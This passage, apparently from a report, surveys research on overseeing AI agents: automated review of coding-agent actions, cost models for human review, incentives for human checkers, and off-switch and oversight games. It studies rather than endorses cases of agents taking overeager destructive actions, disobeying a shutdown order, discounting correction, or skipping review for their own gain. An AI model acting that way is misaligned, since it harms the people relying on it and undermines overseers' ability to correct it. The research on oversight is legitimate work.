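A company can save human attention by having software or an AI review actions first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent. The agent works inside a restricted environment, or sandbox, where its actions run without review, and it needs approval for anything outside. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second AI reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those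 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Without the AI reviewer, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer blocked about 90% of harmfully overeager actions, such as deleting data that the agent shouldn't delete.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put such choices into a formula. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one isn't confident, and a person takes over if the models are too uncertain. The system chooses its thresholds to minimise

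$$\Pr(\text{uncorrected error}) + \lambda_c \times \text{computing cost} + \lambda_a \times \Pr(\text{handing over to a person}).$$

Somebody still has to choose the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$, which are the prices of computing and of human attention, measured in errors.

A different problem is judging a whole batch of work, for example deciding whether this month's changes have a fault rate of 10% or 20%. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy for this called SCALE. Under SCALE, each item is sent either straight to a person or first to an AI and then, if the policy calls for it, to a person as well. Reviewing stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The policy is designed to keep review costs as low as possible while capping the probability of each wrong conclusion, say at 1%.

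SCALE keeps a running total of evidence for the higher fault rate. If a person finds a fault, the total rises by $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$, because a fault is twice as likely at the higher rate. If a person finds none, it falls by 0.12. A verdict from an AI that is right 80% of the time on both faulty and correct items changes the total less, by +0.21 for a flag and −0.08 for a pass. A follow-up by a person is worth about six times as much after a flag as after a pass, since a pass is usually right when faults are uncommon. SCALE stops when the odds favour one rate by more than 100 to 1. If it runs out of items first, it uses a conventional test chosen in advance.

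Ham and colleagues compared SCALE with using only people or only the AI, when an AI check costs 1 and the cap on each error is 1%.

| Cost of a human check | SCALE's saving over the cheaper alternative |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 5 | 19.7% |
| 10 | 36.4% |
| 20 | 21.0% |
| 50 | about 0% |

SCALE uses almost only human checks when they are cheap and relies on the AI when they are very expensive. Mixing the two helps most when the cost is in between. With a human cost of 10 and a cap of 0.01%, the saving was 39.2%. These results come from simulations in which people never make mistakes and the AI's error rates are known. If they aren't known, the company first has to pay for both the AI and people to check a sample. SCALE doesn't decide whether to accept a particular change, so a company could use it to find out whether an agent's work is good enough to stop reviewing, then use the review threshold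 for individual changes.

### How far screening can stretch attention

If cheap AI checks can cover everything, a company might hope to find almost any number of faults with a few good human reviewers. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on this. Suppose a cheap screen looks at $K$ items and picks $B$ of them for careful verification. A share $b$ of all items is worth verifying, and the screen gives $J$ bits of information about whether each one is. The share of picked items that are worth verifying is at most

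$$b + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{JK}{B}}.$$

For example, suppose 1% of changes have serious faults, people can verify 100 changes, and a weak screen gives 0.001 bits of information about each change. Screening 10,000 changes allows a hit rate of at most 20%, compared with 1% for choosing at random. Screening 40,000 raises the limit to 38%, because the second term doubles when $K$ quadruples.

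Real screens may do much worse than the ceiling. Only the top few items get verified, so a screen's performance depends on how extreme the highest scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, the hit rate in this example is only about 2–3%. In You's approximation for weak screens, quadrupling the pool increases the improvement over random choice by about 16% for a bell curve, and by about 41% if a few items have far higher scores than the rest, as in a Pareto distribution with exponent 4. For a company with few reviewers, a screen that occasionally finds an unmistakable fault may therefore be more useful than one that is slightly better on average. You's model assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen.

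### Irreversible losses and unknown prices

All the rules above that include the cost of a fault need a value for $L$. In the running example, reviewing every change is worthwhile only if $L$ is above 55.6, so a company that doesn't know whether a fault costs 50 or 70 can't tell whether to do it. For such cases, Lijo advises reporting the break-even cost and letting readers compare it with their own estimate. This works if the estimate is clearly above or below the break-even cost. It helps less with harms that nobody has experienced, where reasonable estimates may differ a hundredfold. Turan set the cost of letting through a forbidden action at 50 times the cost of a false alarm, and the lowest-cost policy was then to send almost everything to a person. Turan points out that a less extreme ratio would have given a different answer.

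Expected loss can also mislead when a loss is irreversible, because it averages over many repetitions and the company may not survive to repeat them. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions would destroy the company, which is worth 10,000, and the agent makes no other mistakes. The expected loss is 1 per action, so a review that costs 4 isn't worth it by this measure, even if it catches every mistake. Yet after 10,000 unreviewed actions, the company has only about a 37% chance of still existing.

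The alternative is to cap the probability of failure and use the least review effort that stays under the cap. Because risk compounds over repeated actions, a 5% cap over 10,000 actions allows only about 5 failures per million actions, so the monitor must catch 95% of the fatal ones. If $s$ units of effort catch a fatal action with probability $1 - e^{-0.4s}$, this takes 7.4 units on every action, whereas no effort is spent under the expected-value rule.

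A cap still puts an implicit price on ruin. By the formula for the best effort, 7.4 units would be right if ruin cost about 490,000, which is 49 times what the company is worth. The company may accept that price, especially if its failure would hurt other people, but it should know the figure. If the price is too high, the company can often meet the cap more cheaply by targeting its reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and requiring human review for irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload.

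Unfamiliar actions need their own rule because risk estimates are least reliable for them. Yu and colleagues' system sets the chance of error to at least 50% whenever conditions are unlike its training data, which usually triggers a review. When they tried it on ten river stations, it flagged every day at every station. Reviewing everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

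It is also hard to show that a system meets a strict cap. If $k$ audited actions contain no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/k$. About 31 clean audits would show that an agent's success probability is above the running example's review threshold of 0.907, but showing that its failure rate is below 5 per million would take roughly 600,000. For failures that rare, it is more practical to remove the agent's ability to cause them, for example by denying it permission to delete the only copy of the customer database.

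## When the reviewer's interests differ from the institution's

In the models so far, the company chooses how carefully its reviewers check. In practice, it rarely sees how carefully a reviewer reads, and the reviewer decides that herself. She has to make the effort to check carefully, but most of the loss from a careless check falls on the company. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this difference in interests for a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI and check the result. In this report's terms, the worker is the monitor, though she can also do the agent's job, and the institution that employs her is the principal.

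### The worker's two choices

The worker chooses the share $x$ of tasks to delegate and the effort $s$ to spend checking each delegated task, both between 0 and 1. By hand, she succeeds with probability $p_w$ at a cost of $C_w$. The AI succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $C_a$, which is usually close to zero. If the AI's output is wrong, she notices with probability $d(s)$ and redoes the task by hand. Her chance of success on a task is therefore

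$$(1-x)\,p_w + x\,[\,p + (1-p)\,d(s)\,p_w\,],$$

and her expected cost, with $C_v(s)$ for the effort of checking, is

$$(1-x)\,C_w + x\,[\,C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p)\,d(s)\,C_w\,].$$

The worker gains $V_W$ from a success, loses $L_W$ from a failure and bears the whole cost. The institution has its own stakes, $V_I$ and $L_I$, and bears only a fraction $\xi$ of her cost, for instance through wages. She chooses $x$ and $s$ based on her own stakes and cost, and the institution's payoff depends on those choices.

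### Why behaviour switches abruptly

Both formulas are linear in $x$, so the worker's utility has the form $g + x f(s)$, where $g$ is what she gets from working by hand and $f(s)$ is the extra she gets from delegating a task and checking it with effort $s$. Each additional task she delegates changes her utility by the same amount, so she delegates every task if some level of effort makes $f$ positive, and none otherwise. A tiny change in her speed or in the AI can make $f$ positive and move $x$ from 0 to 1.

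Once she delegates, she picks the effort that maximises

$$(1-p)\,[(V_W+L_W)\,p_w - C_w]\,d(s) - C_v(s).$$

If even the first bit of checking burdens the reviewer more than it benefits her, she checks nothing. She therefore does the work by hand, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks it.

In this model, the switch between manual work and delegation is always a jump. The change from unchecked to checked delegation can be gradual, because checking effort can rise from zero. It is also a jump if a brief check finds almost nothing, as with $d(s) = 1 - e^{-\alpha s^2}$.

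### A worked example

With the paper's default numbers, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker's stakes are $V_W = 8$ and $L_W = 6$, the institution's are $V_I = 14$ and $L_I = 12$, and $\xi = 0.3$. Checking costs 1 per unit of effort, and detection follows the second of the earlier effort formulas, scaled to $d(s) = 1 - 1/(1+2\alpha s)$. Manual work costs $5(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ measures the worker's speed. These numbers are chosen to make the effects visible and do not come from data.

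For a worker with $\beta = 0.5$, doing a task by hand costs 2.5. Her utility from manual work is $14 \times 0.75 - 6 - 2.5 = 2.0$, and the institution's is $26 \times 0.75 - 12 - 0.3 \times 2.5 = 6.75$.

| What the worker does | Success rate | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, $\alpha = 1$ | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

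Delegating without checking saves the reviewer 2.5 in effort, and her expected loss from failures is only 1.4. The institution's expected loss from the same failures is 2.6, and it saves only 0.75.

A worker with $\alpha = 1$ maximises $2.8\,d(s) - s$, which gives $s = (\sqrt{5.6} - 1)/2 \approx 0.68$ and catches 58% of the AI's errors. She and the institution are then both better off than before they had the AI, but she still stops reviewing earlier than is best for the institution. Full effort ($s = 1$) would lower her payoff by about 0.07 and raise the institution's by 0.49.

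Below $\alpha = 1/5.6 \approx 0.18$, the reviewer doesn't check at all. Between 0.18 and about 0.37 she checks, but so lightly that the institution would still be better off if she had no AI.

### The three theorems

The paper's first theorem assumes that checking has diminishing returns, that its cost rises at least in proportion to effort, and that the worker's utility from manual work isn't negative. Under these assumptions, workers slower than a threshold speed (0.72 with the default numbers) always delegate, and they check if their $\alpha$ is high enough. Faster workers stay with manual work unless they are good enough at checking to make checked delegation more attractive. For a poor checker, a drop in speed from just above 0.72 to just below it lowers the institution's utility from about 7.1 to 4.9.

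The second theorem gives, for each speed, a level of $\alpha$ above which the institution gains from access to AI. Below that level, the institution loses if the worker delegates and is unaffected if she doesn't. The theorem also assumes that $V_I + L_I > \xi(V_W + L_W)$, meaning that the institution cares more about success, relative to the cost of effort, than the worker does. Finally, it assumes that better checkers catch more errors after adjusting their effort, which could fail because a better checker may put in less effort. In the example, effort peaks at 0.70 when $\alpha$ is 0.71 and then declines, but detection keeps rising.

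Under the same assumptions, the third theorem adds a minimum standard for workers. AI can lift a slow worker who checks well above the standard, and drop a fast worker who checks badly below it. With a standard of 6.4, a slow worker ($\beta = 0.2$, $\alpha = 1$) goes from 6.3 to 8.1 and qualifies. The worker with $\beta = 0.5$ qualified at 6.75 without AI, but with it she needs an $\alpha$ of at least 0.32 to qualify. An institution that hired people for speed may therefore have selected for the wrong skill.

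### How a better AI can lower the institution's utility

With $C_a = 0$, unchecked delegation beats manual work for the worker when

$$p_w - p < \frac{C_w}{V_W + L_W},$$

and for the institution when

$$p_w - p < \frac{\xi\, C_w}{V_I + L_I}.$$

A fast worker with $\beta = 0.8$ who is too bad at checking for it to be worthwhile will delegate to an AI up to 7.1 percentage points less reliable than herself, while the institution would accept a difference of only 1.2 points. She will therefore delegate to an AI with a success rate between about 68% and 74%, although the institution would be better off if she did the work herself. If the AI improves from 65% to 70%, she stops working by hand, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The institution gains from her delegating only if the AI improves past about 74%.

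Improving a worker's checking can backfire in the same way. A worker with $\beta = 0.8$ switches from manual work to checked delegation when her $\alpha$ rises past 0.35, and the institution's utility drops from 7.2 to 7.0 because her checks are still too weak. A bit more training would strengthen them enough to reverse the drop.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the institution's utility when four remedies are applied to four workers, using the paper's model and default numbers. The cost of any training or of the better AI has not been subtracted.

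| Remedy | $\beta=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$, $\alpha=0.25$ | $\beta=0.5$, $\alpha=1$ | $\beta=0.8$, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 5.81 | 8.48 | 7.20 |
| Training that adds 0.1 to $\alpha$ | 5.22 | 6.60 | 8.62 | 7.20 |
| Paying the worker 1 more per success | 4.25 | 5.32 | 7.78 | 6.45 |
| Paying 0.2 per unit of checking effort | 4.90 | 6.18 | 8.57 | 7.20 |
| Raising the AI's success rate to 70% | 6.20 | 6.63 | 9.08 | 6.20 |

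Training helps most where the worker already checks a little. The paper finds that meeting the standard usually takes less training if you raise $\alpha$ than if you raise $\beta$, but this assumes that a unit of each takes the same amount of training, and there is no natural way to compare their units.

Extra pay for success does badly here because most of it rewards successes that would have happened anyway. It does get poor checkers with speeds between 0.70 and 0.72 to return to manual work. The paper also reports gains when the institution tailors the payment to each worker, but that version adds a benefit from higher motivation that grows with the square of the payment, so part of the gain is assumed.

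Paying for effort is better targeted, if the institution can observe effort. Time spent with a file open is easy to record but can easily be faked. The reward also has to be large enough to make the worker check. The worker with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, won't start checking for less than 0.44 per unit.

Under pay for success, the worker also needs a larger stake in the outcome as the AI improves. For the worker with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ to check at all, the difference to her between success and failure must be at least 5.2 when the AI errs 35% of the time, 70 when it errs 1% of the time, and 670 at 0.1%. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's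 error rate. More elaborate rules based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, may slow this growth but can't stop it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The institution makes the AI fail on a random share $\rho$ of tasks to which the institution knows the answers, and pays the worker a bonus $b$ for each planted error they correct. In the simplest version, effort $e$ costs the worker $e^2/2$ and catches a share $e$ of errors, so the worker chooses $e = \rho b$ however rarely the AI fails on its own. Planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 leads to an effort of 0.5 and an expected bonus payment of 0.25 per task. Workers must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real past mistakes. They tested the scheme on real datasets but with simulated workers.

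Some institutions might respond by buying a worse AI. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. In an earlier model, from *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by Athey, Bryan and Gans, the principal likewise invests less in the AI's reliability when it wants human effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides some experimental support, since recruiters given a better AI tried less hard and judged applications less accurately. But if planted errors would keep reviewers attentive, an institution would lose less by using them than by choosing a worse AI.

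### One radiologist's data

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* illustrates the model with one clinician from Collab-CXR, a public dataset of chest X-rays that radiologists read with and without AI. A case counts as a success only if the reading matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the success rate was 44.7% for the clinician alone, 36.8% for the AI alone, and 39.5% for the clinician with the AI. Under the success formula, these rates imply that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, giving $\alpha \approx 0.11$. According to the model, this clinician should work without the AI.

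The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of checking ability comes from a single case. One fewer success with the AI would have made $\alpha$ zero, and one more would have doubled the detection rate.

Other steps depend on judgment. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the estimate of checking cost comes from subtracting an assumed time for using the interface. The analysis also drops the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seems to have overruled a correct AI, because the model doesn't allow for false alarms. And it works out the clinician's stakes by assuming that the observed effort was optimal, so it can't test whether people choose effort optimally. The exercise does show which records an institution would need to fit the model: success rates for the clinician alone, the clinician with the AI and the AI alone, plus the times taken. The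 paper presents the exercise as a mapping from data to parameters, not as validation.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reached a different result about AI assistance with a larger sample from the same dataset, using all 227 eligible radiologists and scoring each condition separately. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. The change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across cases, so an average over 38 cases would have a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, about three times the average gain. Thirty-eight cases are therefore too few to tell reliably which individual clinicians AI helps and which it harms.

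### The assumptions that matter most

The basic model assumes that the worker knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose the fast, poor checker with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ wrongly believes that the AI has improved from 65% to 70%. She delegates without checking, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 4.9. If the AI had really improved, she would do the same, but utility would fall only to 6.2. Underestimating the AI can protect the institution by keeping poor checkers on manual work, but it can also keep good checkers from using the AI. A worker with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ who thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time will refuse to use it, which lowers the institution's utility by about 0.5.

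Self-knowledge may matter too. In Martin's results, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI. But the association was weaker and not statistically significant among the 33 radiologists in the part of the experiment that the clinician above comes from. It also concerns radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses, not their beliefs about the AI.

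The sharp jumps depend on linearity. When the paper adds a cost of $0.1x^2$ for fitting AI into one's work, a poor checker moves gradually from delegating nothing to delegating everything as $\beta$ falls from 0.72 to 0.68. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also blurs the boundaries. In both versions, some workers still delegate when doing so harms the institution. Time limits make this worse, because a worker who would rather do the job by hand may not have time to.

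A less obvious assumption is that the worker is as likely to succeed on tasks the AI got wrong as on any others. This is false if the tasks that are hard for the AI are also hard for her. Suppose she still succeeds on 75% of all tasks but on only half of those the AI fails. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, she cuts her effort from 0.68 to 0.39 because redoing a task is less likely to turn a failure into a success. The institution's utility falls from 8.5 to about 6.7, slightly below what it got before she had the AI. The version with varying difficulty allows for some of this, since both the worker and the AI succeed less often on harder tasks.

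The model also assumes a single decision and fixed abilities. A worker who delegates everything for a year may get slower at doing tasks herself, which would make delegation even more attractive to her. She may also get worse at redoing the tasks the AI fails.

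## When the agent decides whether to ask for review

In the previous section, people decided how much to check, and the AI was a tool with a fixed error rate. Many agents also decide whether to ask somebody before acting. A coding agent that isn't sure whether the company still wants an old feature can delete it, leave it alone, or stop and ask. The games in this section mostly assume that the agent shares the principal's aim, and they show when such an agent would choose to ask.

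### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest game of this kind. An agent is considering one action, worth $U$ to a human, where $U$ can be negative. The human knows $U$. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but has only a probability distribution for $U$. It can act straight away, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

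Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the company wants its change, making it worth 10, and a 10% chance that the change is harmful, making it worth −60. Acting straight away is worth 3 on average, the same as accepting a change unseen in the running example. If the agent waits and the human always decides correctly, the change goes ahead only when the company wants it, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ on average, 6 more than acting straight away.

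In general, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

If the human never makes mistakes, $\Delta$ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent is even slightly unsure whether the action is good or bad. An agent that is 99.9% sure its change is good still gains 0.06 by waiting.

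The gain comes entirely from the information in the human's answer. If the human approved 80% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, and the agent would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the agent no information about whether its plan was good.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability $r$, whether the change is good or bad. Waiting is worth $9r - 6(1-r)$, which exceeds 3 only if $r$ is above 60%. If the agent is 99% sure that the company wants the change, the human must be right more than 94% of the time. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the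 toddler an off switch.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A common way to model this is to let the human allow an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. With $\beta$ near 0 the human is almost always right, and with a very large $\beta$ the decision is close to a coin toss. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that if the agent's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

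$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The coding agent's belief has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 21. If the belief follows a bell curve, $\beta$ can be as high as 73.5. A human with that $\beta$ is very erratic and would approve a change worth −60 about 31% of the time. If the agent learns more and its standard deviation halves, the limit on $\beta$ falls to a quarter of its earlier value. At that limit, the human would approve the same change about 4% of the time.

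Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that deliberately keeping an agent unsure makes it less useful. The agent's expected value is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and extra uncertainty lowers that value more when the agent has more actions to choose from.

An agent that is confident and wrong is a more serious problem, because it will discount the correction it needs. According to MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's reply to the off-switch game, we should want agents that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, an agent's obedience might depend on one small, verified module instead of all its beliefs about human preferences.

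### Repeated decisions and costly questions

The off-switch game lasts one round and asking is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, changed both assumptions. ("CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a class of games in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows.)

In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds, action A is worth −1 and action B is worth +1. The agent proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent now knows that A is bad, but it has 99 rounds left and B may be good. An agent that maximises expected value ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes B in the next. This is disobedient, though fairly harmless. Giving the human a third answer, "not this action", removes the problem. The human can then reject A without shutting the agent down, so a shutdown order means nothing else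 is worth trying.

The assumption that questions are free is harder to drop. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but useless. When questions take up the human's time, an agent that shares the human's goals will sometimes act without asking, even though it isn't certain. The human usually wants this, so a good agent should be expected to ask when the answer is worth the interruption, rather than to defer every time.

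### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati, models a long series of such decisions. An existing AI system proposes an action at each step, and nobody retrains it. A control layer on top of it either lets the action go ahead ("play") or asks for oversight ("ask"). At the same moment, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". Their choices determine what happens:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
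|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep, replace or stop it |

The off-switch game is the special case with one round, a human who always oversees, and no possible correction except shutdown.

This is a *Markov game*. The world is in one of a set of states. In each state the players choose actions, which determine their rewards and the probability of each possible next state. A player's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state. A player's value, written $J$, is its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1.

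Markov games can be very hard to analyse, because what is good for one player may depend on the other's policy in complicated ways. *Markov potential games* are an easier class. In these games there is a single function $\Phi$ of both policies, called the potential, such that when one player changes its own policy, its value changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. We can therefore write the values of the agent ($A$) and the human ($H$) as

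$$J_A = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + W_A(\pi_H), \qquad J_H = \Phi(\pi_A, \pi_H) + W_H(\pi_A).$$

The leftover term $W_A$ depends only on the human's policy, and $W_H$ only on the agent's. Because each player's improvements also raise $\Phi$, standard learning methods will bring the two policies close to an equilibrium even if each player learns separately.

### The local alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati's first theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing (acting on its own) in one state. If the switch benefits the agent, it doesn't harm the human, provided that the game is a Markov potential game and the *ask-burden assumption* holds. This assumption is that $W_H$ does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

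The proof has three steps:

1. The human's policy stays the same, so $W_A$ does too. Any gain for the agent is therefore an equal gain in $\Phi$.
2. The human's value changes by the change in $\Phi$ plus the change in $W_H$.
3. The change in $\Phi$ is not negative, by step 1, and neither is the change in $W_H$, by assumption. The human's value therefore can't fall.

The same argument covers a whole series of such switches, provided that each one benefits the agent and the human's policy never changes.

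The theorem depends mainly on the ask-burden assumption. Subtracting one value equation from the other shows that the change in $W_H$ equals the human's gain minus the agent's gain. The assumption therefore means that whenever the agent stops asking, the human gains at least as much as the agent does. If a coding agent gains 2 by skipping a review and the company loses 1, $W_H$ falls by 3 and the theorem doesn't apply, because it only identifies games without this kind of conflict and doesn't prevent it.

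Giving the players the same reward meets both conditions, because it makes $W_A$ and $W_H$ zero. The paper also describes a protocol in which the only possible correction is shutdown and the human alone bears the cost of questions. This protocol requires that the agent value its proposed action no more highly than the human does.

Two approximate versions allow the players' interests to differ a little. If the two players' values never differ by more than $\delta$, then any switch that gains the agent more than $2\delta$ also benefits the human. And if each player's reward is a shared reward plus a private part no larger than $\kappa$, a switch that benefits the agent costs the human at most

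$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

This limit can be very loose. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 200, four times the penalty for a safety violation in the paper's gridworld.

### A shared reward

For stronger results, Overman and Bayati give both players this reward at each step:

$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{human oversees}].$$

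Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't include the agent's original task, so the designer needs only a list of unsafe actions, a penalty $\lambda$ and two interaction costs. Asking has a cost because people stop giving useful answers when an AI asks too often, as the conference summary of *The Oversight Game* explains.

The *minimum-oversight theorem* is about the pair of policies with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing among all pairs that never lead to an unsafe action. Neither player can lower that cost by changing only its own policy unless it makes the system unsafe. This is almost true by definition, because within the safe pairs the reward consists only of interaction costs, which are the same for both players. If a safe change helped either player, the original pair would not have had the lowest cost.

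A related theorem replaces the ban on unsafe policies with a large enough penalty. If every unsafe pair of policies breaks a safety rule with probability at least $\eta$, the penalty should exceed

$$\frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

The condition on $\eta$ is hard to satisfy because players who can randomise could break a rule as rarely as they like. The proof also uses the full penalty no matter when a violation happens. Later violations should count for less, so the true requirement may be higher.

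The *performance theorem* limits the loss on the original task. Suppose each correction reduces performance on that task by at most $\varepsilon$, compared with letting the original system continue from the same state. The total loss is then at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the human's correction is to shut the system down, the theorem applies only where shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

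None of these theorems guarantees that the players will end up at the best equilibrium. In the running example, suppose that a faulty change costs 60, that oversight always catches it, and that asking costs 1 and overseeing costs 3. With a 10% chance of a fault, the shared reward per change is on average:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −6 | −9 |
| **Agent asks** | −7 | −4 |

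The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee, and neither gains by switching alone. But the agent playing and the human trusting is also an equilibrium. If the human never oversees, asking just lowers the payoff by 1, and if the agent never asks, overseeing just lowers it by 3. The agent does better by asking if the human oversees more than one time in six, while the human does better by overseeing only if the agent asks more than half the time. Which equilibrium two learners reach can therefore depend on their starting strategies.

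The same table shows a limit of the local alignment theorem. When the human trusts, an agent that stops asking raises both players' reward from −7 to −6, as the theorem implies. Both could get −4, but only if the human changes too.

### Two experiments

Overman and Bayati's first experiment used a gridworld of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an agent to walk to a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on its route without retraining it. The human's corrections were deliberately crude, each a random move that avoided the lava regardless of the goal. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

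At first, both players intervened about half the time. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and intervention eventually fell to 28%. In a second version, only the agent received a penalty for asking (0.05), and only the human received one for overseeing (0.5). Violations still fell to zero, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so some requests went unanswered.

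The second experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to unlock a smart lock for tonight's party guests, but doesn't say which email contains the guest list or when the guests' access should end. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a map of safe steps and risky decisions. Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. One copy acted as the agent and the other stood in for the human, and each learned separately.

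Over ten training runs, the average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. The final behaviour was highly selective:

| | Risky decisions | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The prompts told both models to intervene when a task was risky or ambiguous, and before training they already did so at about 85% of risky decisions. They also intervened at 40–50% of safe steps, so much of what they learned in training was when not to intervene.

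In the smart-lock scenario, acting without oversight is worth −32 on average, and asking at every step is worth about −18. The paper values selective oversight at +21. That value falls to between +10 and +13 after counting both players' costs at both risky decisions and the 30% chance that the first check ends the task, but it is still much higher than the other two.

The experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate from a shared reward alone. It doesn't test whether oversight works, because the experiment was designed so that asking and overseeing led to a safe outcome.

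### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant, but a real agent has often read code or files that the human hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the agent has information the human lacks, it should sometimes act without asking, even if it is helpful and the human is perfectly rational.

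In their example, an agent has a piece of code that would delete some files for a user. The agent knows whether the code is of an old or a new type, and only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

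If the agent always asks, a user who doesn't know the code type should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The agent and user do better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The user's knowledge is most useful for new code, because running it on the wrong version crashes the computer, while old code has a positive average payoff even without review.

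A user who knows the agent's policy can also infer from a request that the code is new. Garber and colleagues found that, because requests carry this information, remedies such as giving the user more information or letting the agent send a short message first can reduce how often the agent asks under the best policy. In one variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the user the full version number instead of its first digit raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the agent stopped asking about one of its two types of code. A company that measures safety by the number of requests could therefore mistake an improvement for a problem.

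### Requests that carry no warning

A request for review helps only if the human takes it seriously. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, by Tong, examines this problem. The human knows her preferences, and the agent knows the quality of its proposal. The agent again chooses whether to play or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. A "contextual bandit" is a repeated decision in which one round's action doesn't change the next round's situation, though the players can still learn from what they see.

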